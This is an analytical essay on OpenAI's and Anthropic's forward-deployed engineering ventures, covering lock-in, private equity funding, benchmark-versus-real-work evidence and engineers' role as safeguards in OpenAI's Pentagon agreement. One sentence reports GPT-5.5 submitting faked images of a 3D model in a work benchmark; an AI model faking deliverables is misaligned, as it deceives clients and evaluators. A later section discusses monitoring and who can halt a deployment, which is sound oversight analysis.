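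There is no good measurement of the switching costs themselves either. Activant says that when a programmer at a large company builds something on Claude, the purchasing department can drop it at the next renewal, but that the cost of switching rises "by orders of magnitude" if an embedded team spends eighteen months putting custom code into the main workflows. In Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026), Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group also says that switching becomes much harder once a company has a customised model in its systems. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with figures. Activant invests in technology companies and recommends that customers pay extra for systems that work with any model, so it may have a stake in the answer.

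How much a customer would lose by switching developers depends on what the engineers built. Cleaned-up data and redesigned work keep most of their value with any model. A good set of tests makes switching easier, since the customer can use it to compare a competitor's model on the same cases. Instructions tuned to one model usually need reworking for another. Extra training is the least portable, because a customer that has paid to adapt a developer's model to its own data normally cannot take that model elsewhere.

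Two technical changes may be lowering these costs. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to data and tools, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Activant lists this among the things that make Claude easier to adopt. But an open standard also makes Claude easier to replace, since another developer's model can use the same connections.

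Coding agents also make custom software cheaper to rebuild, as OpenAI's team found at the semiconductor company. If OpenAI's engineers could replace most of their own code there, a competitor's engineers may be able to replace it too. But the new versions ran on Codex, so the customer came to depend less on custom code and more on an OpenAI product.

### What the engineers learn about the customer

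Embedded engineers learn how a company works, including practices nobody has written down. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has warned that AI developers could capture their customers' know-how this way. He has an interest in saying so, because Palantir competes for the same work. But Palantir also invented the role, and he knows how much engineers learn on site.

Anthropic openly wants to reuse some of what its engineers learn. Nicholas Lin, its head of product for financial services, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* that the services venture would help develop deployment "templates" for use at different firms. A template based on earlier projects would make a regional bank's own project cost less, but the banks in those earlier projects might mind if the template included their methods of judging borrowers.

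A promise not to train models on a customer's data would not fully prevent this. An engineer who has learned how one insurer catches doubtful claims still knows it when working for the next. Clients keep hiring consultancies despite the same problem, but a developer can build what it learns into a product and sell it to the whole industry at once.

A developer might also compete with its customers. Activant thinks developers have little interest in doing this. It points to Sierra and Decagon, which sell complete AI customer-service systems and survive, in its view, because no developer wants to run a contact centre. But OpenAI has built a voice platform for a telecoms company's customer service, which is close to what those two firms sell. Activant gives no example of a customer that lost business because its supplier had learned too much, so this risk is plausible but has little evidence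 behind it.

### Private equity owners as a sales channel

Selling to mid-sized companies one at a time is slow. Private equity firms offer a faster route because a large one may own dozens of companies at once. OpenAI says its venture's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. GIC's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone Hellman Friedman and Goldman Sachs* (2026), the press release for Anthropic's venture, mentions a network of hundreds. Reuters reported that OpenAI also offered private equity firms early access to its newest models.

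The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) describes the companies these firms own as a "captive" group of customers, which is probably too strong. An owner can press a chief executive to try a supplier, but it also wants to sell the company at a good price, and a buyer will pay less for a business that depends on an expensive supplier. According to MarketScale, Ode's backers will refer companies they own to it as potential customers, while Ode also looks for work elsewhere.

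Reuters found at least two private equity firms that had turned down both ventures. One was Thoma Bravo, a large investor in software companies. Its managing partner doubted the ventures' long-term profits, and many of its companies were already using AI. Other investors pointed out that a large private equity firm can deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic without investing any money. They thought some firms were joining because their own investors wanted to see a plan for AI.

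Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) gives a more favourable reading: private equity firms hope to own the next McKinsey and want AI expertise available to the companies they buy. On either reading, the benefit to developers is clearer than the benefit to investors, which may be why OpenAI had to offer investors more than a share of the profits.

### The promised 17.5% return

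Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters first reported on 23 March 2026 that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. OpenAI declined to comment. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) noted that OpenAI left the guarantee out of its public announcement in May.

Later reports differ on what the 17.5% figure means. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a return of 17.5% a year over five years. Axios wrote that investors could leave after five years with a 17.5% gain, which might mean 17.5% in total. On $4 billion, a total gain of 17.5% would be $700 million, or about 3.3% a year. Compounded at 17.5% a year, $4 billion would grow to almost $9 billion in five years, a gain of about $5 billion. The annual reading is much more likely, because Reuters' sources compared the offer favourably with similar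 investments, and 3.3% a year would probably be too low to attract private equity firms.

OpenAI bears most of the risk. Reuters reported separately in March that the outside investors would hold preferred equity, which is paid out before ordinary shares, so OpenAI's stake would lose value first if the venture did badly. The Next Web concludes that OpenAI must also make up any shortfall against the guarantee. If the guaranteed return is annual and the investors' stake is worth $6 billion after five years, OpenAI would then owe them about $3 billion.

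In return, the investors accepted a cap on their profits, so OpenAI would keep more of the gains if the venture did extremely well. Axios could not establish the size of the cap. The investors still face one serious risk, that OpenAI might be unable to pay what it guaranteed. If businesses lost interest in OpenAI's models, the venture and OpenAI would probably run short of money at the same time.

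The investors in Ode, Anthropic's services firm, have no such promise. One person told Reuters that Anthropic was offering ordinary shares without special protection. Axios describes Anthropic as a minority shareholder on a par with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, so all three would lose money if Ode failed.

The guarantee is good evidence that OpenAI wanted this venture badly, and probably that it wanted the investors' customers as well as their cash. It fits less well with the idea that the services only need to break even. A 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. If the services made no profit, OpenAI would need $1.4 billion a year in extra model use, at a 50% margin, to cover that. Each of the Deployment Company's 200 or so people would then have to bring in $7 million a year, more than even Activant's hypothetical engineer. OpenAI must expect the firm to grow a great deal,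 to make money on the services, or both.

### Revenue, losses and stock listings

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to reports collected by Dina. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar of revenue. At the end of September its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, adds that this was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month before. OpenAI's president said in early November that most of its revenue now comes from businesses.

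Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Still, OpenAI was clearly behind and had more reason to pursue business customers.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that a joint venture could absorb the early cost of sending engineers to customers, easing pressure on the developers' finances. They also said it would let the developers report this business separately and so give investors a clearer account. The cost argument fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. A parent company normally has to include a business it controls in its accounts, so the Deployment Company's losses would still appear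 in OpenAI's. Anthropic holds a minority stake in Ode and can probably leave most of Ode's costs out of its accounts.

The ventures look too small to have changed either company's results before a listing. If each of Ode's 160 or so engineers brought in $5 million of model use a year, that would add $200 million a quarter, or a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue. At the same rate, the Deployment Company's 200 people would bring OpenAI about $1 billion a year, or 2% of its annualized revenue. At most, the companies could use the ventures to support a promise of later growth.

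The listings seem to have affected who invested. Axios heard that shareholders in one venture could not invest in the other, yet Goldman Sachs invested in both. Axios suggested that Goldman got this exception because both developers wanted its help with their listings. Goldman later appeared first among the banks on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

That document is Anthropic's prospectus, which has been public since 26 October 2026. The shares began trading on 19 November after a record sale of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Parekh wrote in October that he expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. If the listing was Anthropic's main reason for backing Ode, its interest should now fade, but if it keeps sending Ode engineers and money through 2027, it probably had a more lasting reason.

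Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the prospectus that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its $300 million for Ode is about 0.2% of that. Anthropic had less money when it agreed to the venture in May, but it is unlikely to have needed Blackstone's capital to hire 160 engineers, so access to customers is a better explanation for the venture.

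Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A company with such commitments must pay for the capacity whether or not anybody uses it, so it has good reason to want customers who stay. But when capacity is short, a new Ode customer may take computing power from somebody else who would have paid for it, so some of the use counted as extra in the payback sum would not be extra.

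### Evidence against lock-in

Ode can use competing products where a client's requirements demand it, according to MarketScale, which gives clients more choice than a firm that may only install Claude. But this is an exception, since Anthropic's announcement described the work as building "Claude-powered systems". A customer with no preference at the start will presumably get Claude, and would find out how easy it is to switch only when it tried.

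Amazon offers customers a different kind of independence by promising that their own engineers can take over, so they should not have to keep paying for FDEs. If Amazon keeps this promise, it weakens the idea that suppliers make themselves indispensable by withholding knowledge. But Amazon can still profit after its FDEs leave, because it earns money from the systems for as long as they run in its cloud. Microsoft can likewise let customers change models because they stay on its platform.

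Recent sales figures suggest that lock-in was still weak in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, while OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to model quality, saying that customers disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right about quality, many customers can still move their spending when a better model appears. Much of that spending probably goes on coding tools and other products that are easy to replace, so the figures are weak evidence about how easily a bank with a custom system could switch, but they do help explain why a developer would want more customers like that.

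Lock-in also plays a smaller role in Anthropic's stated plans than in Activant's account. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. If Anthropic thought custom systems would keep customers from switching, it would have less reason to fear a competitor's better model.

A customer can check its bargaining position without knowing what its supplier intended. Before each renewal, it can run a competitor's model on its existing tests and estimate the cost of switching. If the two models perform similarly and switching is cheap, the customer has little to fear from a price rise. If it does not own the tests, or none of its staff can run them, it has probably already lost some bargaining power.

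## Whether weak returns come from poor integration or from unreliable models

Models that score very well on tests often bring customers little measurable gain, and both accounts of the developers' motives start from this puzzle. The developers blame poor integration with the customer's data, software and work. If they are right, engineers can get much more out of today's models. But the models may simply make too many mistakes. In that case, engineers could limit the damage with checks and narrower tasks, though a customer might do nearly as well by waiting for the next model.

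Customers want operational value, which is the gain from using a system daily after subtracting the costs of checking, correcting and running it. A model that scores well on a test could fail to provide that value for four reasons. The test may leave out something that real work requires. The model may do single steps well but fail over a long series of them. It may lack the customer's data, background knowledge or permission to act. Or the organisation may be slow to adapt its work to use the model's output. Engineers can help with all four problems, but how long customers will need the engineers depends on which problem matters most.

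### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Programming shows most clearly what tests leave out, because software projects already have people who decide whether work is good enough. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model changes the code and an automated grader runs tests on the change. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) would also read the change before accepting it.

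In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how much this second step matters. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled up the models' results to allow for this strictness. A model with 34% of its changes approved, for example, got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

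Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An engineer who knows the project could write its conventions into the model's instructions, and METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of these problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a first review. The result partly supports the developers, because it shows how models perform when nobody has adapted them to the project.

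The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and later models may do better. METR found some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and uncertain among models that were the best available on release.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this problem in 27 issues and found only one where the grader had rejected a valid change. Overly strict tests therefore do little to offset the gap, at least on these three projects.

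### Freelance jobs with complete instructions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole jobs. Its 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers, covered 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the human's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

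The researchers kept only projects whose briefs and files contained everything needed for the job, and excluded work that required talking to the client or joining a team, so missing context cannot explain the low score. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or empty files. The agents' unreliability in late 2025 was enough to explain why they could complete so few of these jobs without people.

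Scores have since risen quickly. In July, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in *AI打工大排行* ("The big ranking of AI at work"). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the gain. In the July round, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI, added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. BBVA's credit-risk tool benefited from a similar design. But the Center's engineers built their checking loop once and used it on every project, which suggests that developers can build some of this engineering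 into a product instead of sending people to each customer.

A higher score may still not save money, because spending on failed attempts can use up the gain from successful ones. The July test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $930, more than the $633 the average project cost with a freelancer. At a 41.3% success rate and the same spending, each would cost about $360. This comparison is rough because the accepted projects may have been cheaper than average.

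Customers also have to find out which attempts failed. The evaluators in the original study needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare each attempt with the freelancer's finished version. According to 新智元, automated judges were much less reliable and overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model.

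The newest models still fall short on some office work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is one small research organisation, so its tasks are weak evidence of how models would perform at, for example, processing insurance claims. But the result suggests that unreliability remains a problem even as scores rise.

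### How small errors add up

Many business tasks have dozens of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the result. If an agent's errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *pⁿ*, where *p* is its chance of getting each step right. An agent that is right 98% of the time per step would finish 30 steps without an error only about 55% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
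|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To finish 30 steps 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.83% of the time, which is one error in about 585 steps instead of one in 50. A benchmark of short tasks would hardly show the difference, but a customer with a long workflow would soon notice it.

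Real errors often depend on one another, which can make the result better or worse. Suppose an agent handles nine insurance claims in ten perfectly but gets a fifth of the steps wrong in the tenth because it misunderstands a policy term. It still averages 98% per step, but it completes about 90% of the claims instead of the 55% expected if errors were independent. An engineer who finds the misunderstood term can fix most of the failures at once. On the other hand, an agent may lose track of its instructions as a task gets longer. Its later steps are then less reliable, so a 98% success rate measured on short tasks overstates its reliability on long ones.

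Correcting errors matters even more. If a check corrects three quarters of the errors, the uncorrected error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% per step, and the agent completes 30 steps about 86% of the time. A better model could achieve the same improvement, and so could an engineer who adds a test after each important step. The reliability a customer gets therefore depends on the whole system, not just the model.

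*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of reliability directly. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times.

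One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. An agent that succeeds in four of the five runs on every task is 80% accurate but scores only 0.36 for consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest is equally accurate but scores 1. A business would usually prefer the second agent, because it could give people the tasks that the agent always fails.

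Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on general ones. The agents usually handled software tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed. On the general tasks, though, they were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, so a customer cannot safely check only the answers a model rates as doubtful.

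An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. If a better model succeeds in four runs out of five, the consistency score falls to 0.36, even though the model is far more useful. Some of the apparent lack of progress in consistency may therefore come from tasks that models used to fail every time and now complete most of the time. The researchers also used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and an engineer might have made the same models more reliable.

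How reliable a model needs to be depends on how the customer uses its output. A programmer can reject an assistant's bad suggestions, but an unattended agent that issues refunds can lose money when it makes a mistake. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the simulated airline tasks, although the latest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Embedded engineers can often make an unreliable model useful by having a person check its work at the right points, but the customer then saves less labour than they would expect from the benchmark score.

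### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, found wide use of AI but little effect so far. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Altiorem's summary of the paper lists the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank among the four teams that ran the surveys, so the results are close to official figures. About 70% of firms had adopted AI when the executives answered, between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

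Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from having fewer employees. Employees, however, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

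These answers fit all four explanations. The three years began around the time ChatGPT appeared, so for most of them firms had much weaker models than they have now. Executives may also miss small gains. If a tool saves one employee in twenty a tenth of their working time, productivity rises by at most half a percent, which would be hard to see in a company's accounts.

Differences between firms are more informative. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that firms differ substantially. Most firms can buy the same models, so unreliable models cannot be the whole reason some firms gain more than others. Unreliability could still contribute, because a model may do one firm's tasks much better than another's.

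### The claim that 95% of firms get no return

The most quoted figure on this subject, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, is also one of the weakest. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA based on a review of more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Challapally and colleagues called their findings preliminary, but news coverage mostly left that out.

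It is unclear whether the 95% is a share of organisations or of pilots. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gives it as a share of organisations, but also quotes a statement that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value. A company can run many pilots, so the two shares could differ. A pilot that saves $200,000 a year also falls short of millions but has not necessarily failed.

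Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* gives a third version of the figure, in which 60% of organisations evaluated a business AI system, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put a system into production. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore reached production, which is fairly ordinary for new technology. Most of the remaining 95% never ran a pilot, so their experience is not evidence of whether such systems work.

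The sample is also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it would represent two or three of them, and the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%. People who attend AI sessions at conferences are not typical of business leaders. A firm that reports "no measurable impact" may also not have tried to measure it.

The report's other well-known claim, which is more relevant to services firms, is that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for systems that companies built themselves. But companies chose which projects to give to partners, and they may have bought outside help for common tasks with proven products and kept the unusual ones, which are more likely to fail, for their own staff. Companies also tend to sign a contract only after a successful demonstration, whereas an internal project may count as a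 failure even if it ends at the first experiment.

Deployment is also a poor measure of success, because a company that has paid a supplier has a reason to use the system even if it saves little. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had followed similar projects from the start and measured what each one saved. As it stands, it gives little reason to think that an outside engineer would have made the failed internal projects succeed.

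### A field experiment on where to use AI

Much better evidence on integration comes from an experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). It tested whether firms gain little from AI because they do not know where in their business to use it, a difficulty the paper calls the "mapping problem". The sample was 515 fast-growing start-ups in a programme run by the business school INSEAD.

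According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, every start-up received about $25,000 in credits and software and three hours of technical training a week. The researchers randomly assigned 255 of them to a weekly one-hour workshop on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. One case was FazeShift, which automated all eight steps of collecting payments from business customers. The other 260 attended workshops on general business skills. As the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard points out in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, both groups therefore had equal access to AI and technical training.

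The start-ups in the AI workshops found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, or about 2.7 more per firm, and completed 12% more tasks. They were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers, which implies a rise from about 61% to 72%. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

The revenue figure is the most striking result, but it deserves less weight than the others. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) had three main outcomes, registered when the programme began: the number of AI uses, an index of the start-up's progress, and survival six months later. Revenue was a secondary outcome. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest in the top tenth. A few very successful start-ups could therefore account for much of the difference, and the typical one may have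 earned little more than it would have otherwise.

The 44% increase has a different weakness. The workshops taught founders to look for uses of AI, and the founders then reported how many they had found, so some may just have become better at listing them. Having a paying customer is harder to exaggerate, so that result is the most convincing. Buteau also estimates that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by adding uses, but founders who studied successful companies probably learned other things.

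Both groups had the same models, so the experiment is good evidence that firms could get more from models as they are. It is weaker evidence for the value of embedded engineers, because nobody wrote software for these start-ups. An hour of case studies a week seems to have been enough to improve their results, at a tiny fraction of an engineer's cost. If large companies were like start-ups, a developer could help far more of them by teaching than by sending engineers.

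But large companies have older systems and more people who must agree to a change, whereas the founders of a ten-person start-up can reorganise its work over a weekend. A hospital group might learn from the same workshop that it should automate billing, then spend a year getting the billing records out of a thirty-year-old database. The experiment tested whether firms know where to use AI, but much of an FDE's work involves data and access. No experiment of similar quality has tested that work, and most of the evidence on it comes from suppliers' accounts of their own projects.

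### Early losses and the productivity J-curve

Even a well-integrated system may take years to produce returns. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain staff, redesign its work and try things that fail. Statisticians count the cost of this effort but mostly do not count the resulting skills and routines as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error over time is roughly J-shaped.

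Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year, then moves ten employees to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the redesign is worth more than the lost $1 million. Two years later, the same 100 people produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 15% higher than at the start, but this overstates what the firm gets from its resources because it leaves out the earlier work that made the increase possible.

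The early losses can also be real. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used confidential Census Bureau data on American manufacturers and found that AI first reduced performance and later improved it. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, established firms lost the most, partly because they struggled to keep up practices such as monitoring production targets while they adapted. The data predate today's language models, so the losses may now be shorter or smaller. Still, the results suggest that the start-ups in the field experiment had an easier time than a long-established bank would.

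What firms learn during this period seems to matter a lot. Firms that invested more in AI gained about one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, according to *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026). The underlying study, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), traces the gain to lasting knowledge that a firm builds by doing the work. Well-managed firms may both invest more in AI and grow faster anyway, so AI may not have caused all of the difference. But if the study's explanation is right, a company that leaves most of the learning to visiting engineers may miss part of the benefit.

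Suppliers can also use the J-curve as an excuse by describing any bad year as the low point before the gains. But the theory can be tested. If slow organisational change explains the weak returns, firms that started earlier should now be getting more from the same model than similar firms that started later. If both groups improve at the same time, just after a better model comes out, the model was probably the main obstacle.

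### What better models would mean for embedded engineers

Each explanation leads to a different forecast of how much customers will need FDEs as models improve.

| Main cause of weak returns | What better models would change | Future need for embedded engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests leave out what real work demands | Developers can train models on the missing demands, but each customer keeps some standards of its own | Falls, though somebody still has to write the customer's tests |
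| Errors build up over many steps | Agents finish longer tasks without help | Falls quickly, because much of the checking software becomes unnecessary |
| Missing context, data and access | Agents can find and connect more data themselves, but people still have to grant access and settle what the data mean | Falls more slowly, and returns whenever the customer changes its systems |
| Slow change in organisations | Little in the short term | Lasts for years, but more for managers and trainers than for programmers |

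Recent progress favours the second forecast for self-contained work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, without engineers working alongside the clients. Software that a customer pays for today to work around a model's mistakes will probably be short-lived, as most of the custom code at the semiconductor company was.

Demand for FDEs could still grow for some years, even if each customer needs them for less time, because better models also make more tasks worth automating. If each project needs a third as much engineering but customers start four times as many projects, the total amount of work rises by a third.

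A randomised trial could show how much of the problem comes from integration and how much from the models. The developers are in a good position to run one because they have too few engineers for all their interested customers and have to make some wait anyway. Each customer would choose several workflows. Before the trial started, the customer's own experts would set aside test cases and record how long the work took. Half of the workflows, chosen by lottery, would then get embedded engineers for six months, while the rest would get only training and documentation. A second lottery would decide which workflows used the newest model and which used one from a year earlier.

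The main result should be the cost of each correctly finished case, including checking, corrections and model use. The researchers would measure it when the engineers left and again a year later. If the newest model brought most of the gain without engineers, the main problem was unreliable models. If the engineers brought a similar gain with the older model, it was poor integration. Gains that appeared only in the second year would point to slow change in the organisation. Adding a group of workflows with engineers from an independent integrator would test whether it matters that the engineers work for the developer.

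If 20% of the workflows without engineers were saving money after a year, compared with 40% of those with engineers, a trial with about 80 workflows in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more workflows if those in the same company tended to succeed or fail together, or if the engineers also helped colleagues in the comparison group. The Deployment Company could probably run a trial of this size with its current staff.

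## The view that embedded engineers make AI use safer

Many of the checks that make an AI system more useful, such as a second agent that looks for errors, can also prevent harm. Some supporters of embedding also argue that a developer's engineer who works alongside users can protect against misuse and dangerous mistakes in ways that software and contracts cannot. OpenAI relied on this idea in early 2026, when it named forward-deployed engineers as one of the safeguards in its agreement to supply models to the American military.

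### The case for having the developer's engineers on site

The argument assumes that the AI developer's staff know how its models fail. Suppose a health insurer uses an agent to recommend whether to pay for treatments, and an employee confirms or overrules each recommendation. An engineer who has seen the model invent details when a scanned record is hard to read will test the agent on bad scans before the insurer relies on it. OpenAI's work for the telecoms company gives this some support, since its engineers found the voice model's weakness early and told the customer. But the insurer also needs to know which mistakes would hurt a patient, and its own nurses know that better than the engineer does.

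Supporters also claim that people on site see uses that remote monitoring misses. Developers monitor use with classifiers, which are models that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. The insurer's requests all look harmless to a classifier because each is for a summary of a medical record. But an engineer in the office may notice that employees confirm the agent's refusals within seconds to meet a quota, which no single request would reveal.

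Once the engineer has seen the problem, they can change the design before anyone is harmed. The software could require a written reason for every refusal, or send refusals of expensive treatments to a doctor. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because the engineer needs only the customer's agreement to make such changes. A developer working from a distance can usually do little more than block a request or close an account.

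Finally, engineers' reports can improve later models. If the agent keeps giving too much weight to old diagnoses, researchers can add such cases to its training and tests, which may protect patients at insurers that never hired an FDE. OpenAI asks for such reports in its *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering* job advert, which requires managers to "notice early indicators and raise them with urgency". The company judges managers partly on how clearly they inform its research and product teams and how consistently their own teams deliver, and it lets them decide which warnings need action.

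### Advising, observing and stopping

An engineer can give good advice without ever seeing how the customer uses the finished system, and can see a misuse without being able to end it. It therefore helps to separate three roles:

- An adviser recommends designs and limits, which the customer may ignore.
- An observer can see how people use the system, through its records or by working beside them, and has somebody to report to.
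- A person with authority to stop a deployment has the right to halt it and a technical means of doing so, and does not need permission from the people whose use is in question.

Knowing how models fail is enough to advise well, but catching misuse also requires someone to observe how the model is used. Neither is enough to promise that a particular misuse cannot happen, which requires a person or system able to prevent it.

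People who describe embedded engineers often conflate different roles. OpenAI wrote that its engineers would be "helping the government", but the trade press article *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reported this as helping to "ensure compliance" with the safeguards.

### What OpenAI promised the Department of War

Until February 2026, Anthropic was the only large AI developer with models approved for classified work at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Department wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed on 27 February. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department within hours, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with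 the Pentagon*.

OpenAI described the terms a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on 2 March. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI also runs its own technical controls, including classifiers it can update, and says these let it check independently that the Department respects its limits. The contract allows all lawful uses. It rules out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or for intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

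As the remaining protection, OpenAI promises that some of its FDEs will help the government and that safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". Both groups will be "cleared" to see classified information. OpenAI calls their presence "additional assurance" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

OpenAI published little else about them. It did not say how many there would be, whether they could read the military's requests or pause the system, or whom they should tell if they saw misuse. "In the loop" might mean that a safety researcher approves each new use or gets a summary every few months. The only remedy OpenAI mentioned for a breach was ending the contract.

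Gizmodo reported that OpenAI executives had said on X that the engineers would help monitor the Pentagon's use of its AI, which would make them observers. But on 3 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that "you do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. An engineer in that position is an adviser and seems to have no authority to halt an operation.

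The Department has a serious reason to refuse such authority. Commanders can't rely on a system that a contractor's employee might switch off during a battle, and an enemy might find a way to use the same switch. Altman himself said people should be "terrified" of a private company deciding what is ethical in the most important areas. According to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the Department had proposed in its talks with Anthropic to keep the ability to disable the system for itself, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Department avoid the restriction.

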